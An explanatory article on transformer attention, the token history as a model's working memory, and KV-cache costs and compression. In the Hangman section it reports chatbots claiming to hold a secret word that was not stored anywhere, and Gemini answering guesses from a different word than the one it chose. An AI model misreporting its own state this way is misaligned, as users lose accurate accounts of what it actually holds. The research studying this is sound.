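# Attention in Transformers and the Token History as Working Memory

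## How attention reads earlier tokens

Attention is a neural network operation that computes, for one position in a sequence, a weighted average of information from other positions. It is the central component of the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and earlier tokens influence the next one only through attention. In 2014, attention was added to recurrent networks for machine translation. Recurrent networks are an older design that keeps a running summary of the preceding text. In 2017, a team working mostly at Google removed the recurrent part and kept the attention, creating the transformer.

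### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

Tokens are a compromise between letters and words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) explains that single letters would make sequences very long, while whole words would require an enormous vocabulary and leave the model unable to handle new words. Models usually use common word segments such as "ing" and "pre", plus single characters so that any word can be expressed. Common English words usually have their own token. Other languages tend to need more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count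 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A table called the embedding matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model learns these numbers, along with its other weights, during training, when it repeatedly predicts the next token across a large body of text. They stay fixed when people use the model. The token "bank" therefore starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and the rest of the network has to adapt that vector to its context.

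### Recurrent networks and the fixed-size state

Before the transformer, the leading models of text were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a vector called the hidden state, which it updates at each step. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, give the standard update:

h_t = sigm(W_hx · x_t + W_hh · h_(t−1))

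Here x_t is the vector for the current token, h_(t−1) is the hidden state from the previous step, the two W's are learned weight matrices, and sigm maps each resulting number to between 0 and 1. The hidden state stays the same size however long the text is, so whatever the network retains of the text has to fit inside it, and each new token overwrites part of what was there.

*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes a model made of two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the source text, and its final hidden state serves as a summary of the whole input. The decoder generates the translation from that summary. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) conjectured that this single summary vector was a bottleneck and proposed a way around it.

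Their encoder keeps a vector for every source word. Before the decoder writes each word of the translation, a small network scores every source vector against the decoder's current state. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The decoder receives the weighted sum of the source vectors, which is computed anew for every word it writes.

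Bahdanau and colleagues trained this model and a plain encoder-decoder on the same English-French data, with 1,000 hidden units in each recurrent network. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the plain model scored 17.82 and the attention model 26.75. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still higher than the plain model. The plain model's score fell steeply as sentences grew longer, while the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even at 50 words and beyond. One test sentence defined an "admitting privilege" as a doctor's right to admit patients, based on the doctor's status as a health care worker. The plain model translated the opening well but ended with a phrase about the doctor's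 state of health.

Researchers can also inspect the weights directly. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put its weight on "Area" while writing "zone", then on "Economic", then on "European".

The case against the fixed-size state was weaker in 2014 than these numbers make it look. Sutskever and colleagues used no attention, compressed each sentence into 8,000 numbers, and had no trouble with long sentences. They fed in the source sentence backwards, which places its first words close to the first words of the translation and makes learning easier. The reversal alone raised their score from 25.9 to 30.6, above the 28.45 that the best attention model of Bahdanau and colleagues reached on the same test set. Their network was also far larger, with four layers and 384 million weights. A fixed-size state can evidently hold a sentence if it is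 large enough and the words arrive in a favourable order. Attention removed the need for the state to grow with the text, which matters much more for a book than for a sentence.

### Queries, keys and values

Bahdanau and colleagues still used recurrent networks on both sides of the attention step. A recurrent network must compute the state at step 99 before the state at step 100, so it cannot process the positions of a training sentence in parallel. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, which drops recurrence and lets the positions of a sequence exchange information through attention alone.

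At each layer of a transformer, every position holds a vector. Three learned matrices turn that vector into a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the position needs from elsewhere, the key is what other positions' queries match against, and the value is the content that the position passes on. To update one position, the model takes the dot product of its query with each key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results), scales these scores, applies softmax, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation fits on one line:

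Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the number of entries in each query and key.

This example uses invented numbers and the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", from Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. The model is updating the vector at "it", and the example includes only the tokens "chicken", "road" and "because". The query at "it" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "chicken", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "road" and (1, −1, 1, −1) for "because". The dot products of the query with these keys are 4, 2 and 0. Each vector has four entries, so the model divides the dot products by √4 = 2 and gets scores of 2, 1 and 0.

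Softmax raises e to each of these, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing by that total yields weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now let the value vectors be (1, 0) for "chicken", (0, 1) for "road" and (1, 1) for "because". The output is

0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33).

The result is closest to the value of "chicken" but includes some of the value of "road". That is reasonable at this point in the sentence, because "it" would refer to the chicken if the next words were "was too tired" and to the road if they were "was too wide".

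Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so the output always includes some of every token. The weights also always sum to 1, so if the sentence contained a fourth token whose key also produced a score of 2, that token would take a weight of 0.40 and "chicken" would drop from 0.67 to 0.40, even though the score for "chicken" had not changed.

Dividing by √d keeps the network trainable. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With the 64 entries that Vaswani and colleagues used, unscaled scores would typically fall within about 8 of zero, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight nearly 3,000 times the other. Softmax then puts almost all the weight on a single token, and the gradients that training uses to adjust the network's parameters become tiny. In the small example, skipping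 the division would have changed the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

Vaswani and colleagues also replaced the small scoring network of Bahdanau and colleagues with the plain dot product, because computers can calculate it with fast matrix multiplication. Any position can draw on any other in one step, whatever the distance between them, whereas in a recurrent network the information has to pass through every step in between. But each position's query has to be compared with every key. For a sequence of n tokens with vectors of size m, the work in an attention layer grows as n²m, against nm² in a recurrent layer. Attention therefore took less computation for sentences of a few dozen tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, but it takes more once the text has more tokens than the vectors have entries.

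### Heads, layers and the residual stream

Attention returns a weighted average, so a position that needs both the subject of the sentence and the nearest adjective would get a mixture of the two from a single attention operation. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight attention heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own query, key and value matrices. Each head used vectors of 64 numbers instead of 512, which kept the total computation close to that of a single full-size head. On development data, one head scored 24.9 BLEU, eight heads scored 25.8, and 32 very small heads scored 25.4. Plots of the weights suggested that heads had specialised. In one layer, two heads at the word "its" concentrated their weight on the word it referred to.

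After the attention step, a feed-forward network (two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them) processes each position separately. The attention step and the feed-forward network make up one layer, and a model stacks many layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin.

Both steps add their output to the vector already at a position rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Information that one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it out. An attention head moves information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. The queries and keys determine which tokens the information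 comes from, and the value matrix, together with an output matrix that writes the result back, determines what information is moved. These two computations are mathematically separate, so Elhage and colleagues could analyse them one at a time.

Their simplest model has no layers, so it can only embed a token and convert the embedding straight into a prediction. Because nothing moves information between positions, it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A single attention layer lets an earlier token alter that prediction. With more layers, later heads compute their queries and keys from vectors that earlier heads have added information to, which makes more complex behaviour possible. Induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, appeared only in models with at least two attention layers.

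### The causal mask and generating text

A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. Transformers enforce this with a causal mask. Before softmax, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The token "it" in the example can draw on "chicken" and "road" but not on "tired", which comes later. Because the mask applies at every position, a single pass over a training text of 1,000 tokens produces a prediction at each position, all computed in parallel.

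Because of the mask, the vectors at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so adding text at the end leaves earlier vectors unchanged. A running model can therefore store the keys and values it has already computed and reuse them. This store is called the KV cache.

To generate text, the model converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, usually with one more matrix and another softmax. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the program picks "all" after "So long and thanks for". The model then computes new probabilities for the longer phrase, with "the" at 0.77 and "your" at 0.17. From the next step on, attention processes the model's own output exactly like text that a person supplied.

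The token history is everything the model conditions on at a given step, both the original text and what the model has written since. The context window is the largest token history that a model accepts. Some early designs had a fixed limit because they learned a separate vector for each position and had none for positions past a set maximum. According to Jurafsky and Martin, current models condition on tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, or more.

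### Position

The attention formula does not depend on a token's position. Shuffling the keys and values in the same way leaves the weighted sum unchanged. A single attention layer without position information would compute identical outputs at the last word of "the dog bit the man yesterday" and "the man bit the dog yesterday". Phuong and Hutter write that a transformer without this information would treat its input as a "bag of words".

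That is slightly too strong for language models, since masked attention does distinguish positions, as *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) points out. The first token can attend only to itself and the second only to the first two, so after one layer the vector at each position reflects what came before it. Deeper layers therefore receive some information about word order, but designers still supply it directly.

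Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sines and cosines to each token's embedding. Each pair of entries oscillates at its own rate as the position increases, with wavelengths from about 6 positions to about 63,000, so every position gets a distinctive pattern. Learned position vectors worked almost equally well in their tests. The researchers kept the sines and cosines because they hoped the model would handle sequences longer than those it was trained on.

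Most current models instead use rotary position embedding, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) identifies as the most common strategy. It changes the queries and keys and leaves the embeddings alone. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The angle is 7θ for a token at position 7 and 4θ for a token at position 4. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them, and these rotations change that angle by 3θ. Positions 107 and 104 give the same change, so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens.

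Different pairs turn at different speeds. Under the usual formula, with 128-entry keys and a constant called the base set to 10,000, the fastest pair completes a turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. The fast pairs separate neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones track rough distance across a long document. The slow pairs also cause problems on texts longer than any in the training data, because they reach angles that never occurred in training. Several recent models avoid this by rotating only part of each query and key. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) rotates 64 entries in its experiments, with a base of 100, so even the slowest pair completes a turn in roughly 540 tokens. The remaining entries match on content alone, at any distance.

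### From the 2017 translator to current language models

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer to translate. Their larger model scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-to-German test, more than 2 points above the best earlier result, which came from an ensemble of several networks. It trained in 3.5 days on eight graphics processors. A smaller version trained in 12 hours and scored 27.3, with about a third of the estimated computation of the competitor that used the least, which scored 25.16. The larger model used roughly as much computation as Google's recurrent translator but scored almost 4 points higher, and it used clearly less computation than the ensembles.

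That network had an encoder and a decoder. The encoder read the whole source sentence without a mask, so each word could draw on the words on both sides of it. The decoder wrote the translation under a causal mask. Each of its layers had an extra attention step, with queries from the translation and keys and values from the source, much as in the design of Bahdanau and colleagues. Most of today's language models keep only the masked decoder, without the extra step. The question, documents and answer are all in one sequence, and the model uses a single kind of attention for all of them.

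The model documented in *ZGCM-1* (2026), built for mathematics and for search, shows how far the dimensions have moved:

| | 2017 transformer (base version) | ZGCM-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers | 32 decoder layers |
| Weights | 65 million | 7.39 billion |
| Size of the vector at each position | 512 | 4,096 |
| Heads per layer | 8 | 32 for queries, 8 for keys and values |
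| Position information | sines and cosines added to embeddings | rotation of a third of each query and key |
| Reach of attention | all permitted positions in every layer | some layers cover everything, others only recent tokens |

The model's context window is 256,000 tokens. It uses grouped-query attention, in which there are fewer key and value heads than query heads. Each group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values, which cuts the storage for earlier tokens to a quarter. Some layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only recent tokens. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested such a restriction for very long sequences, but noted that information from far back would have to pass through several layers to arrive. The model also has layers with full attention, which can read distant tokens directly.

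*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar decoder with another common change, a mixture of experts. Its feed-forward step contains many alternative networks, and each token passes through only a few of them, so a model with about 12 billion weights does roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary one with 2.5 billion. The position of the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers in a workable range, has also changed. In the original 2017 design, it came after each addition to the residual stream and rescaled the whole sum. In current models, it usually comes before each attention or feed-forward step and leaves the stream unchanged, so describing the stream as a plain running sum fits them better than the original.

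The attention formula has changed less than the designs around it. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen et al., 2026) catalogues 59 model releases from 14 families and finds that designs have grown more varied, with many models now combining several mechanisms. It also compares 11 of the strongest open-weight models as of September 2026 and finds that direct retrieval from individual earlier tokens still plays a role in them.

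## What a transformer carries from one step to the next

A transformer language model can draw on three kinds of memory. Its weights hold what it learned in training, such as grammar and the capital of France. Its token history holds the material of the current task, including what the model has written so far. Outside stores, such as files and databases, hold text that a program can copy into the token history. When a customer asks a chatbot about a late parcel, the model uses its weights to understand the question, takes the order number from the token history and gets the delivery record from a database.

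In psychology, working memory is the information a person holds in mind for the task at hand, as opposed to lasting knowledge. A common argument is that a transformer's only working memory is its token history.

### The argument and its premises

The argument rests on three premises. The weights do not change while people use the model. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the weights and the tokens in the history. Each step of generation adds one token to the history and passes nothing else on. If these premises hold, any fact about the task that influences a later token must either appear in the history or follow from it. One computer could stop halfway through an answer and delete everything except the history, and a second computer with the same weights could use that history to finish the answer with the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences.

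Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut (2025) write in *Echo State Transformer* that a transformer has "no internal memory per se" and has to process the whole sequence again at every step. They compare this to an infinite working memory and contrast it with a human reader, who compresses a book and forgets most of its words.

The premise that the weights stay fixed between tokens is the safest. A developer may train a new version of a model on old conversations, but that happens between releases.

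The claim that a step adds only a token is true of the model alone, but not of the model and its tools together. Many models can write a request that makes a program search the web, run code or edit a file. If a model saves a phone number to a file, the number outlasts the step and even the conversation, but it has no effect on the model's probabilities until a program copies it back into the history. The same goes for conversations that a provider stores. Developers can continue a conversation on OpenAI's servers by sending an identifier for the previous response, but they still pay for all the earlier input tokens, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state*.

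The KV cache passes more than a token from one step to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the keys and values at one position contain thousands of numbers in every layer. A model could work out a plan at one position, and later positions could read that plan from the cache without it ever appearing in the text. But the model computes the cache from the tokens, so anyone with the weights and the text can recompute it. Deleting the cache therefore loses no information, though recomputing it takes time. The tokens hold all the information carried from step to step, but the model also carries forward the results of its earlier computation on them.

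Generation is random only when the program draws a token from the model's probabilities, so a random choice can affect later steps only through the token drawn. This matters when a model has to keep a secret.

### A recurrent network with a growing state

The same argument applies to recurrent networks, which people usually describe as having a memory. A recurrent network that starts from the same initial state and reads the same tokens reaches the same hidden state, so someone who deleted that state could rebuild it from the text. Its output, too, depends only on its weights and token history, so this dependence does not distinguish a transformer from a recurrent network.

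*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) instead emphasizes when a network selects information. A recurrent network has a fixed-size state, so it has to filter information as it arrives. A transformer keeps its whole history and often postpones choosing what is relevant until it needs the information. Suppose a long witness statement mentions a green coat on page 3, and a question about the coat's colour follows on page 200. A recurrent network can answer only if it kept the colour in its state before anything marked it as important. A transformer still has a key and a value for the word "green", so a query from the question can match the key and retrieve the value.

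It is also possible to describe the transformer itself as a recurrent network. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, replace the hidden state vector with a matrix H and write the update in each layer as

(output_t, H_t) = f(x_t, H_(t−1))

where x_t is the vector for the current token and H_t has g(t) rows. With g(t) = 1, this is an ordinary recurrent network. If g(t) never exceeds some constant k, the network has a bounded memory. A transformer is the case g(t) = t. Its state in each layer consists of the keys and values of all the tokens so far, and each step appends one row. Oren and colleagues note that the description fits equally well when a program recomputes the keys and values instead of caching them.

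Oren and colleagues count a transformer's state as unbounded even if its context window is fixed, because the model discards nothing between steps and, in their view, only the available computer memory limits how many tokens it can process. When they forced models to discard the entries with the least attention, performance on some tasks hardly suffered, so the models were not using their whole state for those tasks.

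A transformer can be described as having no internal memory or as having a state that grows with every token, and both describe the same computation. Older recurrent networks can revise their hidden state when new information arrives, whereas a transformer only appends rows to its state and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. If a report gives a meeting time as 3 p.m. and later corrects it to 4 p.m., both entries remain, and later positions have to give more weight to the correction.

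### Whether activations prepare for later tokens

The rows of this state hold processed information, not just each token's identity. Earlier research had shown that the activations at one position, meaning the numbers the network computes there, can partly predict tokens further ahead. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* Under "pre-caching", the model computes things at one position that help only later. Under "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the results also turn out to be useful later.

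Training allows pre-caching. When the model makes a poor prediction at position 50, the training signal flows back through attention and also adjusts how the model processes positions 1 to 49. Wu and colleagues blocked this path, so the computation at each position learned only from the prediction at that position. They compared these models, which they called myopic, with ordinary ones.

The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers, and the target at each position is sometimes the current number and sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small network does best if it computes and stores each sine when the number arrives, before it is needed, and adds up the stored results later. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to do this, with a normalised error between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic transformers had errors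 between 0.97 and 1.26, about as bad as always answering zero, which gives an error of 1.26.

The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They measured cross-entropy, which is low when a model gives high probability to the token that comes next.

| Model | Cross-entropy |
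|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens improved the score by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 94% of that improvement. At this size, most of the gain from earlier positions comes from breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia language models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and the effect of pre-caching grew with size. Current models are much larger, so pre-caching probably matters more in them. These experiments also used passages of only 64 tokens, which leaves little room for preparation.

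The task also affects how much a transformer's computation on the prompt reveals about each later token. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures this in models trained on an artificial grammar and on path-finding problems. For the grammar, the prompt computation was informative mostly about the next few tokens. For path-finding, where an early wrong turn can ruin the answer, it stayed informative much further ahead.

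### Hangman as a test of hidden state

Hangman shows the limits of what the token history can hold. The host thinks of a word, shows only its length, and answers guesses about its letters. A human host remembers the word. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot can do the same when it has only the visible conversation to work from.

They consider an agent whose reply depends only on the public conversation so far and the latest message. The agent may choose its reply at random, but the probabilities come from that text alone. They ask it to satisfy two conditions:

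- **Hidden-state consistency:** every reply matches what the rules require for one fixed secret.
- **Public underdetermination:** until the rules themselves settle the answer, the conversation remains compatible with at least one other secret.

They prove that no such agent can guarantee both. Suppose the guesses so far leave only "cake" and "lake", and the player asks whether the word contains a C. The answer must be yes if the secret is "cake" and no if it is "lake". But the conversation is identical in both cases, so the agent's probabilities are too, and they can't make yes certain in one case and no certain in the other.

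The proof assumes that the secret could differ between two games with the same conversation, so it doesn't cover a model that always picks "planet". That model's secret is in its weights, and it can answer every guess correctly while the conversation still fits other words, so it meets both of Baldelli and colleagues' conditions. The theorem applies to a host that chooses a word at random and then has to stick to it, because the random choice has to pass through a token, and in this setting every token is public. Real models are somewhere in between. In Baldelli and colleagues' games, a 120-billion-weight model heavily favoured "planet", and a smaller one from the same family often chose "python".

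A host without a secret can also be impossible to catch within a single game. Mozer and colleagues point out that a model can play a number-guessing game without choosing a number, as long as each reply fits the earlier ones. In the example above, a host could say yes to the C with probability one half and then stay consistent with that answer. Its games would look exactly like those of a host that had picked one of the two words at random. Someone could tell the two apart only by asking the same host different questions at the same point in the game.

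### The forked-dialogue test and the private notepad

Baldelli and colleagues did this by copying the conversation. A program played the guesser for four turns, and the researchers then split the game into separate branches. In one branch, the program asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, it asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the clues, and one was the revealed word. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four, and had not given the secret away earlier in the conversation. In a second task with the same design, the model played a patient with a hidden medical condition, and a trainee doctor questioned it.

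A host with no secret word would rarely pass. If five words fit the clues and the host picks one at random in each branch, it has a one in five chance of confirming the revealed word and a four in five chance of rejecting each of the others. Its chance of passing is 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%, and it is lower if more words fit.

Each entry in the table is the percentage of passes in 50 games. The table covers two sizes each of the open-weight model families GPT-OSS and Qwen3, with sizes in billions of weights.

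| Method | Hangman: GPT-OSS 20 / 120 | Hangman: Qwen3 32 / 235 | Diagnosis: GPT-OSS 20 / 120 | Diagnosis: Qwen3 32 / 235 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 / 12 | 4 / 12 | 2 / 26 | 12 / 14 |
| Four retrieval systems (range) | 0–6 / 6–14 | 2–6 / 2–8 | 0–4 / 2–50 | 8–20 / 6–28 |
| All earlier reasoning kept | 94 / 82 | 94 / 98 | 66 / 54 | 16 / 82 |
| Notepad, model decides when to write | 50 / 72 | 12 / 78 | 46 / 50 | 14 / 26 |
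| Notepad, updated after every turn | 76 / 98 | 92 / 100 | 70 / 96 | 18 / 56 |

When the model has only the public conversation, its Hangman scores are close to what a host with no secret would get. The four retrieval systems save notes from a conversation and bring back the relevant ones later. They failed at Hangman because they saved the player's guesses and the rules of the game, but never the word, which had not appeared in the conversation. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that these systems do no better than the plain model, which is true of Hangman, but in the diagnosis task three of the four beat the plain 120-billion-weight model, and one reached 50%. The model's strong preference for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, may explain part of this, because a diagnosis that it names in every branch out of habit looks the same as a secret it kept.

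The notepad is a short block of text with the model's goals, facts and current notes. In the most successful version, a separate call to the model updates the notepad after every turn, and the program inserts it into the next prompt, hidden from the player. The notepad usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what keeping all the earlier reasoning took. Giving the model a tool and letting it decide when to write worked less well, especially for the smaller Qwen3 model. Whether the researchers split the game after two, four, six or eight turns, the 120-billion-weight model passed 8–18% of Hangman games without private memory and 96–98% with the notepad.

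The notepad is part of the token history, since the model reads it as tokens in its prompt. The theorem applies only to chat systems in which the player can see every token that the model conditions on, so it does not rule out a transformer keeping a secret in hidden text.

The smallest GPT-OSS model usually rejected every candidate, including its own, while the larger one often confirmed several words at once in Hangman. The smaller Qwen3 model tended to reveal its condition in the diagnosis task, which probably explains its poor scores there with every method. In a real exercise, the trainee could miss such failures because they see only one branch, and each answer in it may sound plausible.

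### What chat products keep between turns

Many models now write hidden reasoning before they answer, and a later turn can use it only if the provider keeps it in the history. On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1), Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three claimed to have a word and answered a guess about the letter A. When the researchers then asked whether the word was written down anywhere, all three said it was not. This is weak evidence because the question invited that answer, but Gemini's reasoning summaries are stronger evidence. In the first turn, the model chose "GALAXY". In the next, it told the player there was no A, based on the word "JUNGLE".

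Developer documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI is consistent with this result. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps reasoning only for the current turn, including any tool calls within it, and the server strips older reasoning from the prompt. OpenAI states that its models before GPT-5.6 leave out reasoning from earlier turns by default.

Newer models often keep the reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic lists Opus models from 4.5 on, Sonnet models from 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5 and all its Fable and Mythos models as keeping all of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reuse earlier reasoning by default, and GPT-6.1 Sol supports reusing it. With Claude models, the developer receives the reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with the rest of the conversation, and the server decrypts it to build the next prompt. The reasoning takes up space in the context window and is billed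 as input, like the rest of the token history.

This kind of memory can still disappear. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a Claude model can read the reasoning of only some other models. If an application switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 during a conversation, the server leaves out Fable's reasoning when Opus answers. In a game of Hangman, Opus would not have the word that Fable chose in its reasoning, but the word would return if the application switched back.

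These documents describe the developer interfaces, and the ChatGPT and Claude apps may handle reasoning differently. For Gemini, a forum post titled *Does deleting the "Thinking" block in Google AI Studio affect the next response?* quotes Google documentation as saying that the model can't access its thoughts from previous turns, but the quotation may be out of date.

A model can answer inconsistently even when its secret stays in the history. Mozer and colleagues describe a game in which Gemini 3 had to think of a number and answer "higher" or "lower" to each guess. It chose 42 in its reasoning and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60, but when the player then guessed 42, it answered "lower" again. Mozer and colleagues state that the number was still in the model's input, so the model failed to use it. The result would have looked the same if the app had dropped the reasoning, as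 it seems to have done in the "GALAXY" game. The forked test gives clearer evidence because the researchers themselves kept the reasoning in the prompt. The larger GPT-OSS model still failed 18% of the Hangman games and 46% of the diagnosis games, although in some of those failures it may have given the secret away.

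## How the history is stored, and what storing it costs

A transformer handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and fills the KV cache with a key and a value for each token in every layer. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token reads the cache and adds its own key and value to it. The cache does not store queries, because each position uses its query only once, to update itself.

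Without the cache, the model would repeat the prefill for every token it writes. For an answer of 500 tokens to a prompt of 10,000, it would process about 5.1 million positions, compared with about 10,500 with the cache.

### The cost of a million tokens

Prefill compares each position with itself and every earlier one, so a prompt of n tokens requires n(n + 1)/2 comparisons in each head of each layer. For a million tokens, that is about 5 × 10¹¹. During decode, each new token after a million-token history requires another million comparisons per head and layer.

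The cache also takes up memory. Llama 1 65B, which Meta released in 2023, is a convenient example because it has a plain design. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, in *LLaMA*, list 80 layers, 64 heads, and a vector of 8,192 numbers at each position, which leaves 128 numbers per head. Each head stores a key and a value for every token, and a number in the usual 16-bit format takes 2 bytes:

80 layers × 64 heads × 2 vectors × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 2,621,440 bytes

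That is about 2.6 MB per token, roughly a million times the size of the token, and 2.6 TB for a million tokens, though Meta did not design the model for histories that long. Its 65.2 billion weights take only 130 GB in the same format, so the cache would be larger than the weights after about 50,000 tokens. A provider can use one copy of the weights for many users at once, but each conversation needs its own cache.

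Memory size limits how many users a computer can serve at the same time. The hardware in *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) had room to decode six requests together at 128,000 tokens each, but only two at 195,000. Decoding also slows down. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues explain in *GQA* (2023) that the processor has to load the weights and all the keys and values from memory at every step, and that this transfer is a severe bottleneck.

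Each factor in the multiplication above is a design choice, and developers have since found ways to reduce all of them.

### Sharing and compressing keys and values

The first attempts to shrink the stored history reduced the number of key and value heads. In multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, all the query heads in a layer share one key head and one value head. Grouped-query attention, which ZGCM-1 uses, is a compromise that divides the query heads into groups and gives each group its own key head and value head. With eight groups, Llama 1 65B would need 328 KB per token instead of 2.6 MB.

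Ainslie and colleagues tested both on T5, a Google model with an encoder and a decoder. They converted existing models by averaging the key and value matrices of the heads in each group, then trained them for another 5% of the original number of steps. The scores in this table are averages over seven datasets for summarisation, translation and question answering.

| T5 model | Key and value heads | Seconds per sample | Average score |
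|---|---|---|---|
| Large | one per query head | 0.37 | 46.0 |
| XXL | one per query head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| XXL | 8 groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| XXL | 1 for all | 0.24 | 46.6 |

Using eight groups made the largest model more than five times as fast and lowered its score by 0.1 points. Using a single shared head, known as multi-query attention, was only slightly faster, lowered the score by 0.6 points, and made training less stable. When Ainslie and colleagues trained smaller multi-query models from scratch, the models diverged as soon as they moved on to tasks with long inputs.

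The next target was the number of values stored per token. Multi-head latent attention stores one short vector, called a latent, in place of all the keys and values in a layer. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives the computation:

c = W_D · h, k = W_UK · c, v = W_UV · c

Here h is the vector at the token's position, c is the latent, and k and v are the keys and values of all the heads. The three matrices are fixed after training, so the model can store only c and compute k and v from it. It can also compute attention scores without rebuilding the keys, because the dot product of a query with W_UK · c equals the dot product of W_UKᵀ times that query with c. The model can multiply the query by W_UKᵀ once and take the dot product of the result with every stored latent.

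Rotary position embedding would break this shortcut, because it rotates each key by a different angle after the multiplication. DeepSeek therefore puts the position into a small separate key and also caches that key. According to *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026), the content part of the cache shrinks from 2 × heads × head size numbers per token to the length of the latent. A Llama-sized layer with a latent of 512 numbers and a positional key of 64 would store 576 numbers per token instead of 16,384.

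### Reading only part of the cache

Shared heads and latents make each entry smaller, but every query still reads all of them. DeepSeek Sparse Attention has each query read only a selection. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small extra network, the lightning indexer, which scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ_j w(t, j) · ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

The q's are small queries from several indexer heads, k(s) is a small key for the earlier token, the w's are weights that depend on the current token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs normal attention only on those. With 128,000 tokens in the history, it picks about one in 60.

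The indexer has to predict which tokens the main attention would have used. DeepSeek started from a finished model with full attention, froze it, and trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps to reproduce the model's attention weights, summed over all heads. It then turned on token selection and trained everything together for another 15,000 steps, so that the model could adapt to attending to fewer tokens. The resulting model performed about as well as its predecessor on short and long inputs.

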